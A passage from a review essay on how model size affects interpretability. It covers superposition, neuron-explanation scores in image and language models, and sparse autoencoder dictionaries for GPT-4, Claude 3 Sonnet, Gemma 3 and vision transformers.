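Elhage's team left open whether superposition would disappear with enough scale. In their experiments with far more features than dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned, so the number of features per dimension stayed the same.

In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied much larger versions of the toy model, with 10,000 features of which about 50 were active at a time. Narrow networks stored some features and dropped the rest, even though all the features were equally common and important. Wider networks stored more, and beyond a critical width they stored all of them. The number of stored features per dimension was always above one. It peaked around the critical width and then fell, because there were no more features to add.

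The critical width is roughly proportional to E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. With 10,000 features and 50 active, this expression is about 265. With 10 million features and the same number active, it is only about 610. But a network of that width would have around 16,000 features per dimension, and it would need 10 million dimensions to give each feature its own. So a model could be wide enough to represent every feature and still have a lot of superposition.

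If crowding rises with width and then falls, clarity would fall and then rise, much like the valley in Olah's curve. This could also explain why the valley would begin later for language, since the critical width is greater when there are more features. Guo and colleagues also found that the critical width rises when some features are much rarer than others, as words are in text. They don't draw this connection to interpretability themselves. The analogy is also imperfect because the toy model has a fixed number of features, whereas a larger language model can keep learning rarer and rarer facts.

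*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) compared the theory with real language models. In the paper's toy model, when superposition was strong, squared overlaps shrank in proportion to 1/width and so did the error, largely regardless of how common each feature was. Liu, Liu and Gore also examined four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and measured the overlaps in the final matrix, which turns activations into predictions. The squared overlaps fell roughly in proportion to 1/width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell in proportion to 1/width^0.91, close to the predicted 1/width.

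Squared overlaps shrink more slowly with parameter count than with width. In another well-known set of language models, Liu and colleagues found that parameter count grows as about width to the power 2.5. A model with ten times the parameters is therefore about 2.5 times as wide, and its squared overlaps should be about 40% as large.

The final matrix is a favourable place to test whether width reduces crowding, because the vocabulary fixes the number of features there. If width doubles and the vocabulary stays the same, crowding has to fall. In the middle layers, where models represent concepts rather than tokens to output, a wider model may learn more features, and nobody knows how many. Shi and colleagues list as an open question whether the share of features in superposition vanishes as width grows.

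They also cite a result that points to more spreading out in larger models. When researchers ablated a single neuron that tracks the context of a text, the loss rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. One neuron accounts for less of the larger model's behaviour, perhaps because the model spreads such features over more neurons or has backups.

Superposition is also hard to measure in real models. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters and found that activations overlapped more for one word in two senses, such as "bank" in "river bank" and "savings bank", than for two words with the same meaning. Some apparent superposition may therefore come from the shared word. The effect weakened in later layers of GPT-2, but it was present at every layer in all nine models.

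Width is also only one part of size. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) compares models of different shapes that all have about 20 million parameters. The model with a single layer 1,276 dimensions wide had a loss of 1.29 on held-out text, while one with 20 layers, each 296 wide, had a loss of 1.06. The better model was less than a quarter as wide, so by the toy theory each of its layers should have more interference, although it has more layers. According to Liu and colleagues, developers going from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters have mostly added depth, which the toy model leaves out.

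In the toy model of *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), the best width roughly doubled with each tenfold increase in training compute. If real models behave like this and learn more than twice as many features with ten times the compute, they will represent more features per dimension as developers scale them up.

Architecture could also matter. A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks and uses only a few blocks for each token, so it can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. Elhage and colleagues expected such models to have less superposition, because they could use separate neurons for German text and for Harry Potter. But having more neurons doesn't guarantee that each one represents a single feature. Shi and colleagues describe work in which polysemantic neurons formed even though every feature could have had its own dimension,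 because several features happened to start out on the same neuron and stayed there during training.

### Discrete inputs and varied data

Olah's last explanation is that the pattern is specific to vision, or even to the models he studied. It predicts nothing about larger language models, and if it is right, the curve shouldn't be applied to them. Others have suggested more specific differences between images and text.

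The guess from the valley discussion that discrete inputs such as tokens favour cleaner algorithms than pixels do came from a tiny network trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 10 plus 5 is 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer does this with numbers up to 112. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles using standard trigonometric identities. The sum wraps around automatically because a full turn returns to the same angle.

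The algorithm is clean, but it is odd evidence for the conjecture because the network turns its discrete input tokens into sines and cosines, which are continuous. Modular addition also has an exact mathematical solution, unlike recognising dogs, so the task may explain the clean algorithm better than the input does. Training a second network to do the same sums from pictures of handwritten numbers could separate the two explanations. If its addition were just as clean once it had recognised the digits, the pixels would complicate only the first few layers.

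Larger networks don't fit the conjecture well either. InceptionV1's early layers are its clearest, but they should be the hardest to interpret if the mess came from processing pixels. The first feed-forward layer of a language model is often extremely polysemantic, which is also unexpected if tokens lead to clean processing. The rarity of features explains both facts more easily. The conjecture could still hold for tiny networks, where processing pixels takes up a larger share of the parameters.

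Another conjecture, from Hilton and colleagues' *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), is that interpretable features arise if and only if the training data is diverse enough at the relevant level of abstraction. They studied networks that learned to play CoinRun, a simple platform game with program-generated levels, and found that networks trained on more levels tended to have more interpretable features. A network that sees only a few levels can memorise what to do at particular spots, whereas one that sees thousands needs a general detector for obstacles.

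This explanation is close to the overfitting one and makes similar predictions. Photograph classifiers should be easier to interpret than digit classifiers because photographs are more varied, and a larger model should be easier to interpret only if it is also trained on more varied data. Internet text is extremely varied, so language models should have interpretable features too, though superposition may still make them hard to find.

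Modular addition is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. Sums of two small numbers vary little, but the network trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, a far larger share of its possible inputs than any image model sees. It also memorised its training sums first, and the clean general algorithm took over only after much longer training. A researcher who examined the network halfway through training would have found something much messier, even though its size and data were the same.

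## Rating single neurons in image and language models

In theory, a larger model's neurons could be easier or harder to understand, depending on how many more features the model learns. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this with human participants in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They hypothesized that scale might help, partly because larger models have more units to devote to separate features and partly because models trained on more data make more human-like decisions.

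### A forced choice between two images

The team compared nine image models. The smallest, InceptionV1 (which they call GoogLeNet), has 6.8 million parameters. The largest, a much newer convolutional network called ConvNeXt-B, has 89 million. Some pairs of models had the same architecture but different training data. For example, one version of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, was trained on about a million labelled photographs, and another was trained with the CLIP method on 400 million captioned pictures.

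The team drew about 84 units at random from each model, 767 in total. For each unit, participants saw nine reference images that activate it very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. They also saw two new images, one from each end of the range, and chose the one they thought activates the unit more. If the strong references all showed birds and the weak ones all showed cars, a participant would choose the new image with a bird. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The team collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed its quality checks, and about 30 people rated each unit.

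Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine models, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. The models' accuracy at classifying photographs varied far more, from about 60% to 85%. Training on 400 million pictures did not raise the average score, although in both CLIP models the later layers were easier to interpret than the early ones. The newest architectures, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored slightly below GoogLeNet, the oldest model in the comparison.

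The team also tried synthetic reference images, which a program generates to activate a unit as strongly as possible. These helped participants less than photographs did for every model tested, and the more accurate classifiers had lower scores when synthetic images were used.

The test images behind the 80% score were among those that activated a unit most or least strongly, out of more than a million. For two of the models, the team repeated the experiment with test images from around the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more than about 99% of images do. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic references they fell almost to chance. They fell further as the test images became less extreme. The team checked that activations tail off smoothly, so the milder images probably don't trigger a separate kind of response. Participants had learned to recognise the images that activate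 a unit most strongly, which is much less than knowing how the unit behaves in general.

### What the forced choice can't show

The study covers only a thirteenfold range of model sizes, and its largest model, ConvNeXt-B, is small at 89 million parameters. Other researchers had already built a vision transformer about 250 times as large, with 22 billion parameters, but had not released its weights. The team also designed the experiment to detect differences of ten percentage points, the smallest they considered practically relevant, so it could have missed a smaller effect of model size.

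The test also assumes that single units carry the features. If a larger model has clearer features but spreads each one over many units, participants would see no improvement. All nine models are classifiers or, in the case of CLIP, image encoders that can serve as classifiers, so the results may not apply to models that generate pictures.

Colin and colleagues later found a problem with the task. They repeated it for two of the nine models but replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on the vision transformer because they could still work out the likely answer by ruling out a test image that resembled the weakly activating references.

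The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Against the new baselines, ResNet-50 is 23 points above chance and the transformer about 26, so their order reverses. But a higher baseline leaves less room for improvement. ResNet-50 gained 23 of a possible 40 points and the transformer about 26 of a possible 46, or roughly 57% in both cases, so the two models are equally clear by this measure. This leaves little support for the idea that newer architectures are worse, although Colin's team did not measure baselines for the other seven models.

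### Replacing the participants with a program

Rating all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the test. Their program uses DreamSim, a model of how similar two pictures look to people. For each test image q, it calculates the average similarity s to the strong references E⁺ and to the weak references E⁻, and takes the difference:

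Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

The probability of choosing correctly between the strongly activating test image q⁺ and the weakly activating one q⁻ is then

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

The function σ converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The team set the constant α using 5% of the units that people had already rated. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such choices.

The program reproduced the human results well. Its scores correlated with people's at 0.98 across models and at 0.80 across individual units, where noise in the human ratings limits the correlation to about 0.82. The team also used the program to choose the easiest and hardest units in two models before anyone had rated them, and 236 new participants largely confirmed its predictions.

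The team then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. The clearest units scored around 0.95 in every model. Most of the difference between models came from their least clear units, as some models have many units that score close to chance. A researcher could therefore find a few clear units to study in almost any of these models, but understanding every unit would be much harder in some than in others.

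More accurate models tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of between −0.5 and −0.6. Accuracy often increases with size but isn't the same as size, and wide layers scored higher than narrow ones. That fits the theory that width relieves crowding, though the team warns that width may be confounded with other factors, such as a layer's depth. They suggest making models wider rather than deeper as one way to make them more interpretable.

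Another experiment held size constant by tracking one ResNet-50 through training. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then declined while its accuracy kept improving. The team suspects that the network first learned simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaced them with more complex ones. This result appears to count against Olah's curve, on which a classifier should eventually become easier to interpret as it gets stronger.

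But the program may be measuring something slightly different from Olah's clarity. It gives high scores to units when the images that activate them most look alike. Even an untrained network, which has learned no concepts, scored above chance, apparently because its units depend heavily on colour. Conversely, a person can easily name the CLIP neuron that responds to yellow things and to the written word "lemon", but its images look very different from each other. Some of the decline in scores during training could therefore come from features becoming more abstract rather than less coherent. The program also performs the original forced-choice task, so it may benefit from the same process of elimination.

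### GPT-4 explains the neurons of GPT-2

The best-known ratings of language neurons come from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). The OpenAI team used GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, to explain the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

GPT-4 first received excerpts of text that strongly activate a neuron, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short explanation such as "references to dates". In a separate step, GPT-4 received only this explanation and some other text, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the true activations a and the simulated ones s:

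r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²]

The sums run over all tokens, and ā and s̄ are averages. Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 10 and 0. A simulation of 0, 0, 8 and 0 scores a perfect 1 because the score doesn't depend on scale. A simulation of 0, 8, 8 and 0 scores 0.58 because it wrongly predicts activation on the second token. A simulation unrelated to the neuron would score around 0.

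Neurons activate rarely, so a test on random text alone would contain few activations to predict. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that Bills's team therefore also scored explanations on a mixture of strongly activating and random excerpts. In a more rigorous test, the team replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's output changed. This test required too many resources to use widely, but the correlation was a reasonable substitute.

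Most scores were poor, and the average was about 0.15. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a shorter summary of the work, reports just over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, or about one in 300. Most of these neurons were "not very interesting".

The team also explained models of different sizes, and Atkinson and Feucht report that scores "plummet" as the explained model grows. OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain, and larger models usually have more layers. Others can't check the trend using the neuron explanations that OpenAI released. OpenAI later added a set for GPT-2 small, but it warned in a notice reproduced by Ecosyste.ms that the method was slightly different and that the results aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-2 XL.

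### Is it the neurons or the explainer?

Scores could fall because the neurons of larger models are harder to understand, or because GPT-4 in 2023 was not good enough to explain them. There is evidence for both explanations.

OpenAI found that more capable explainer models wrote higher-scoring explanations, that GPT-4's explanations improved when it had to consider counterexamples, and that people still wrote better ones. A year later, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) described all 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, which has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. Its explainer wrote 25 candidate descriptions and kept the one that predicted activations best. It also wrote separate descriptions of what makes a neuron strongly positive and what makes it strongly negative.

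On a sample of 100 neurons, these descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55, when rated with a simulator that Choi's team had trained for the task. With a simulator not trained for the task, prompted in much the same way as that of Bills's team, the scores were 0.38 and 0.34. Even 0.38 is two and a half times the average for GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model.

Choi and colleagues point out that their set-up differs from the earlier one in many ways, including the text and the model explained. They also studied only one model, so they can't show how scores change with size. But their results show that a much larger model doesn't necessarily have lower scores than GPT-2 XL. The results also weaken OpenAI's suggestion about later layers, because Llama's scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again.

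How well a neuron can be explained depends on the neuron as well as the explainer. In Llama, the neurons that were hard for the automated explainer also tended to be hard for the human expert. Bills's team found that training the models under study with different activation functions, the formulas that determine a neuron's output, raised the scores without a change to the explainer.

Polysemantic neurons make the two causes hard to separate. If a neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts, an explanation that mentions only cats can't score well. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides a neuron's activations into groups with different meanings and refines an explanation of each. These explanations predicted activations significantly better than those written in a single pass. The single-pass explainer fell short only because the neurons had several meanings.

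A better test would use one family of models that differ only in size and explain their neurons with increasingly capable explainers. If the gap between small and large models shrinks as the explainers improve, much of the fall in scores was due to GPT-4's limits as an explainer. If the gap stays the same with every explainer, the neurons of larger models are probably harder to explain. The 2023 results alone don't show how much each cause contributed.

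### What the explanation scores measure

Even an explanation with a good score may be unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the explanations from Bills's team in two ways. It checked whether a neuron activates on the text that its explanation describes, and on nothing else. It also used activation patching. If a neuron represents years, patching in its activation from a sentence about another year should change how GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 1999 is". Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the paper found little evidence that the neurons had the causal role their explanations implied.

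*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) compared the scores with those of rules that ignore the explanation. On 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. The test files list the five most strongly activating excerpts first, and a rule that used only this order scored 0.227. A rule given each excerpt's true average activation, but nothing about individual tokens, scored 0.288.

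These comparisons are a little unfair to GPT-4, because Chen devised the file-order rule after seeing the data and no simulator has access to the true averages. But they still show that a score of 0.16, or even 0.28, does not prove that anyone has understood a neuron. Chen does not conclude that published rankings are wrong, so scores may really have fallen with model size even if their absolute values mean little.

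### Newer comparisons

The 2023 experiments used models that are now very old, and more recent work suggests that size has a different effect. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) mainly studies a model designed to have few active neurons, but it also tests ordinary language models of three widths. A language model used an explanation of each neuron to decide which texts activate it, and the score was its average accuracy over 100 neurons, where chance is 0.5. As the width setting rose from 1 to 4 to 32, the ordinary models' score rose from 0.565 to 0.605 to 0.667. The wider models had somewhat clearer neurons, although even the widest scored much closer to chance than to perfect.

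Bills's team found the opposite, but the two experiments varied different things. Larger commercial models usually have more layers as well as wider ones. In image models, too, the wide layers scored higher. Scores of this kind are also unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the texts, the sample of examples, the explainer and the wording of explanations, and found that such choices affected scores more than the type of sparse autoencoder did. Comparing sizes is only meaningful if every model goes through exactly the same procedure, and ideally through several.

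The most relevant recent human ratings come from Colin's team, who tested sparse autoencoder features rather than single neurons. Their two models trained on labelled photographs differ mainly in size, with about 22 million and 86 million parameters. The larger model scored higher on the clicking task, and different people's descriptions of its features agreed slightly more. The descriptions matched the images almost equally well for both models. One pair of models can't establish a trend, but these results give no sign that the larger model is harder to interpret.

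If Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire are right that most neurons are understandable even in very large language models, the drop in 2023 was probably due mainly to the explainer. Independent human ratings of neurons across a wide range of model sizes would be a good test of this. It would also help to rate clarity separately from polysemanticity, as *SemanticLens* does in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025). A single score can make a neuron with two obvious meanings look as bad as one with no recognisable meaning, but separate ratings could distinguish them.

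Cost limits how thoroughly people can check explanations. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) estimates that having three people check one explanation against every input in a dataset would cost around $600 for a single neuron. The forced choice costs less than $4 per unit at the 2023 study's prices, but it covers only extreme examples. *Beyond Top Activations* therefore explores ways to choose a small, informative set of inputs for people to label.

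### Can the image and text scores be compared?

The published scores for image and language neurons can't be compared. People scored 80% on image neurons, which is the percentage of correct choices on a task where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4 scored 0.15 on GPT-2 XL, which is a correlation, where an unrelated guess gives 0. The image participants looked at examples and never had to put the unit's meaning into words, whereas the language score depends on a short verbal explanation. The participants also judged only whole pictures from the extremes of the unit's activation range, while GPT-4 had to predict an activation for every token.

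The classification scores in *Sparse Transformer* look more comparable, since chance is again 50%. Its widest ordinary model scores 0.667, compared with 80% for image models, but these scores come from different tasks and judges. The image score also falls sharply when the test images are slightly less extreme, so the apparent advantage of image models could shrink or disappear with milder images.

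A fair comparison would use the same test for images and text. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) adapts the simulation score to vision models, so both could share that score. The forced choice could also work for text, with nine strongly and nine weakly activating excerpts in place of images. Researchers would have to choose test examples from the same percentiles and measure the baseline for each model as Colin's team did. They would also have to decide what counts as one activation, since an image unit's score usually averages over the whole picture and a language neuron has a value for every token. Finally, they would have to choose comparably useful models. GoogLeNet was a good photograph classifier with 6.8 million parameters, whereas GPT-2 XL, with more than 200 times as many, was a poor assistant.

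## Features found by sparse autoencoders as models grow

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) search for features directly, including those that a model spreads over many neurons. As the studied model grows, the dictionary size needed to reconstruct its activations with a given error could change, and so could how many of the dictionary's entries a person or another model can name. There is decent evidence on dictionary size and much less on how many entries can be named.

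### How an SAE learns its dictionary

Most of the SAEs discussed here work on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it. An SAE approximates the list, x, as a sum of dictionary entries. Each entry is a fixed direction dᵢ of length 1, multiplied by an activation fᵢ that is never negative. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs to minimise

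L = ‖x − (b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

averaged over many tokens, where b is a list of constants. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds a cost for every active entry, so the SAE uses an entry only if it reduces the error enough to justify that cost. A higher λ means fewer active entries and a larger error.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) drops the sparsity penalty. Its SAE keeps the k most active entries for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researchers choose the number of active entries directly. They can use the same k for every model, which makes the models easier to compare.

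A dictionary can have low reconstruction error without being useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could store a separate entry for every possible activation and reconstruct everything perfectly with one active entry per token. Such a dictionary would contain no structure. Olah's team encountered a mild version of this problem with digit classifiers, where an accurate dictionary needed about as many entries as there were pictures.

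### Larger models need larger dictionaries

Gao's team trained SAEs on a series of OpenAI models of increasing size, up to GPT-4, that all shared GPT-4's architecture and training set-up. With k fixed at 32, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. The error also fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. To see how much that can matter, suppose the error is proportional to n^−0.2 in a small model and n^−0.1 in a large one, where n is the number of entries. Halving the error then takes 32 times as many entries in the small model and 1,024 times as many in the large one. (These exponents are invented.)

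This is better evidence about the effect of size than most, because the models differ in little else. But a fixed k may limit a larger model more. If the larger model has more features active at once, 32 entries will leave out more of them, however large the dictionary is.

Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula to their GPT-4 results. With 32 active entries, the formula gives an error of about 0.42 for a dictionary of 131,000 entries and 0.30 for one of 16.8 million. On this scale, 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation. So a dictionary 128 times as large removes less than a third of the error, and by the same formula even an infinite dictionary would leave an error of 0.20. The team suggests that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that an SAE can't capture efficiently.

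The team's largest dictionary reduces GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute, yet it scores 98.2% on another common measure. That measure counts perfect reconstruction of the activations as 100% and deleting them as 0%. Deleting them does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

The evidence on whether dictionary entries can be named is less precise. The team quickly recognised patterns in many entries, but for a large fraction, especially in GPT-4, randomly chosen activations did not yet fit a single meaning well enough. The team thought that better methods, larger dictionaries and more training might fix this.

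A recognisable pattern can also suggest too broad an explanation. One feature activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word 'stop'" scores highly on the test that Bills and colleagues used for neurons, although it also covers sentences with "stop" in which the feature doesn't activate. Gao and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because the features become rarer and more specific. Such scores may therefore make large dictionaries seem more interpretable than they are.

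The team therefore tested naming and reconstruction together. In GPT-2 small, they described each entry by simple patterns of words, used only those descriptions to predict when the entry would activate, and ran the model on the predictions. Performance suffered less when the dictionary was larger and fewer entries were active at a time. A larger dictionary helped people explain more of the model's behaviour, at least in this small model.

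### What the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet missed

Templeton's team at Anthropic applied SAEs to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model released in March 2024. Anthropic has not disclosed how many parameters the model has. The team trained dictionaries of three sizes. In all three, on average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

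| Entries in the dictionary | Entries inactive over 10 million tokens | Entries in use | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

Most entries in the largest dictionary were therefore dead. This was partly a training problem, since only 7% of entries were dead in Gao's largest dictionary.

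The live features were often more sophisticated than the rather shallow ones the team had earlier found by applying SAEs to a one-layer transformer, such as one that predicts biology nouns after "the". In Claude, one feature activates on mistakes in code, from misspelled variable names to division by zero, in several programming languages, but not on misspelled English. When the researchers strongly activated it on correct code, Claude made up an error message. When they suppressed it on faulty code, Claude predicted the output the code would have given without the fault. Other features activate on both text and pictures of the same thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

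These are much crisper abstractions than the one-layer model's, as Olah's curve would suggest, but a commercial assistant differs from a one-layer transformer in far more than size.

Templeton and colleagues also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, using another Claude model to explain each one and predict its activations. The features were significantly easier to explain. The researchers then looked through 50 of each themselves and found that the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts. This finding is hard to reconcile with Cammarata's claim about neurons in large models.

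The dictionaries were also far from complete. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. To see which concepts were missing, the team checked 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common names usually had a feature and rare ones didn't. A concept was more likely than not to have a feature once its frequency passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live entries, which is a little less than once in 12 million tokens for a dictionary with 12 million live entries.

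By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live entries, over 80 times as many as the largest dictionary had. The team expects the training text would have to grow in proportion. The compute needed for training depends on the number of entries multiplied by the amount of text, so it would rise roughly 7,000-fold.

A dictionary can represent a concept without having a dedicated feature for it. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are together enough to identify New York City. The 60% figure may therefore understate how much the dictionary captures about the boroughs, though a researcher looking for a feature for one of the missing boroughs would still not find it.

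The number of features in a dictionary is also a poor measure of what a model has learned, because a larger dictionary can split existing features into more specific ones as well as add new subjects. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became 11 more specific features in the largest. In the same region of feature space, the two larger dictionaries had earthquake features that matched nothing in the smallest.

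### Gemma Scope 2

Outside researchers can examine the activations of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, but not those of GPT-4 or Claude. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 at five sizes: 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) hopes researchers will use them to debug and audit models, for example to deal with hallucinations and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

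Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 entries, and four layers of each model also have dictionaries of about 65,000 and 1 million. The dictionary sizes and basic training method are the same for all five models, which makes the collection a good starting point for comparing models across a hundredfold range of sizes.

The accompanying evaluation doesn't compare model sizes on how well entries can be explained, because its ratings cover only the 1-billion-parameter model. As in *Sparse Transformer*, a rating depends on how well a language model can tell from an explanation which texts activate an entry. McDougall and colleagues found that larger dictionaries and more entries active at once made the reconstruction more accurate but had little effect on these ratings. Entries that activated often were slightly harder to explain.

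Anyone could now run the same test on the other four models without training any SAEs. Dictionaries of equal size might still cover different shares of each model, so a fair comparison would report the reconstruction error alongside the ratings. Researchers also don't need to use the largest dictionary available. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the 262,000-entry version for most people looking for features connected with a particular behaviour.

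Fewer tools are available for the larger models. McDougall's team trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. These tools are related to SAEs and help researchers trace how features affect each other across all of a model's layers. A transcoder's number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers.

### What changes when the model handles images

Researchers have mostly adapted these methods from language models, and the adapted versions lack some conveniences. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a software toolkit for vision transformers and describes the main differences.

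A language model's tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, so a researcher can list the tokens on which a feature activates and often infer its meaning from the list. An image patch is a block of continuous pixel values that rarely recurs exactly, so the researcher has to look at many patches and judge what they have in common.

A vision transformer's intermediate states are also harder to read. With a language model, a researcher can apply the final output matrix to the activations in a middle layer and see which next tokens already score highest. For "The Colosseum is in", "Rome" might appear near the top of the list well before the last layer. A vision transformer has no vocabulary of tokens to predict. An image classifier has category names, but DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled pictures, has no outputs in words. Researchers can instead measure how similar its activations for one picture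 are to those for others, or use an image generator to turn the activations back into a picture.

Training objectives differ too. Language models mostly learn to predict the next token, which gives researchers an obvious output to test. Vision transformers may learn to name categories, match pictures with captions, or represent pictures without any labels. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), add that vision has few ready-made tasks like completing the sentence about John and Mary. Even for two photographs of the same category, a model may use different computations to reach the right answer.

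Image models have one advantage in that some can be used to label their own features. CLIP places pictures and text in a shared space, so a researcher can label a feature with the text closest to it. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* extends this to models with no connection to text. Its method collects the pictures that activate a unit most, crops them to the relevant part, and passes them through a CLIP-type model. It then averages the results and picks the closest label from a list.

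The method's reliance on a list of labels is also a weakness, because a unit may respond to something that isn't on the list. In one photograph classifier, three units that affected the category "ox" matched none of the labels. Someone had to look at the pictures to discover that the units responded to palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which often appear in photographs of oxen. Kim and colleagues object more generally that such methods miss subtle concepts.

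### Dictionaries for vision transformers

Joseph's team trained over 80 SAEs, mostly on CLIP and on DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. Each dictionary had 49,152 entries, and reconstructing CLIP's activations accurately required more than 500 active entries per patch. A comparable reconstruction for GPT-2 small requires 12 to 74 per token. On this evidence, a researcher studying what CLIP represents at one position has to read a list roughly ten or more times as long as for GPT-2 small.

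Joseph and colleagues offer several explanations. Pictures may contain more information, or SAE training methods developed for text may suit them badly. The units of comparison are also unequal, because this version of CLIP divides a picture into only about 50 patches, whereas GPT-2 can take in 1,024 tokens. A whole picture has roughly 25,000 active entries and a full-length text has 12,000 to 76,000, so the difference disappears when whole inputs are compared.

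The number of active entries is partly the researchers' choice as well. Colin's team allowed at most 38 per patch and still obtained features people could often understand. But Joseph's team found polysemantic features in its SAEs with 64 or 128 active entries, and suspected the SAEs needed more.

In image models, reconstruction error may not mean that the SAE has left out knowledge the model needs. In some layers of CLIP, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions improved the model's predictions, possibly because the SAE removed noise.

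In the most thorough survey of these features so far, Kim's team trained SAEs on three vision transformers of about the same size (an ordinary image classifier, DINOv2 and CLIP) and described some 6,600 features by hand. In a separate blind test, the researchers and 16 non-experts judged whether individual features and neurons were interpretable. Both groups rated the features clearly higher than the neurons in every layer.

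Features in the early layers looked meaningless when people saw only whole pictures, but made sense once the display also showed the patch that activated them. One detects L-shaped corners, but only if the corner fits inside a single patch. Features deeper in the network respond to things like the foreheads of various animals. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some of their features represent things like the narrow space between two objects, which a person can learn to see but can't easily put into words. A test that requires a short verbal explanation would undervalue such features, and image models may have more of them than language models.

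Kim and colleagues then connected the features across layers. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the classifier first detects green, then a round shape, then round fruit, and finally this variety of apple. To test such explanations, the team kept only the features in each one and set the rest to typical values. Averaged over explanations of many sizes, this preserved 94% of the classifier's output for the right category, compared with 61% for explanations made of neurons and 30% for random sets of features. The figures for features were lower for DINOv2 (85%) and CLIP (82%).

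The explanations also helped identify misleading cues that the classifier relied on. For example, it partly recognised freight cars by the graffiti on them. Across seven categories with such cues, removing one of these features per category made the model better at telling the real object from a picture with only the cue, and lowered its overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The team trained its SAEs on a single consumer graphics card, in 12 to 14 hours per model.

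Researchers also found that vision transformers have detectors for curves at different angles, built from line detectors much as in InceptionV1. This suggests that some findings about convolutional networks also apply to vision transformers.

Kim and colleagues call vision transformers substantially harder to understand than convolutional networks, partly because they are "more 'polysemantic'". They cite three earlier works for this but did not measure it themselves. One is about language transformers, and another, *Toy Models of Superposition*, uses tiny networks and artificial data. The third, the SemanticLens paper, studies real image models, but one of its main examples of polysemantic units comes from VGG-16, an old convolutional network. It also reports that wider and more accurate models tend to have more specialised units.

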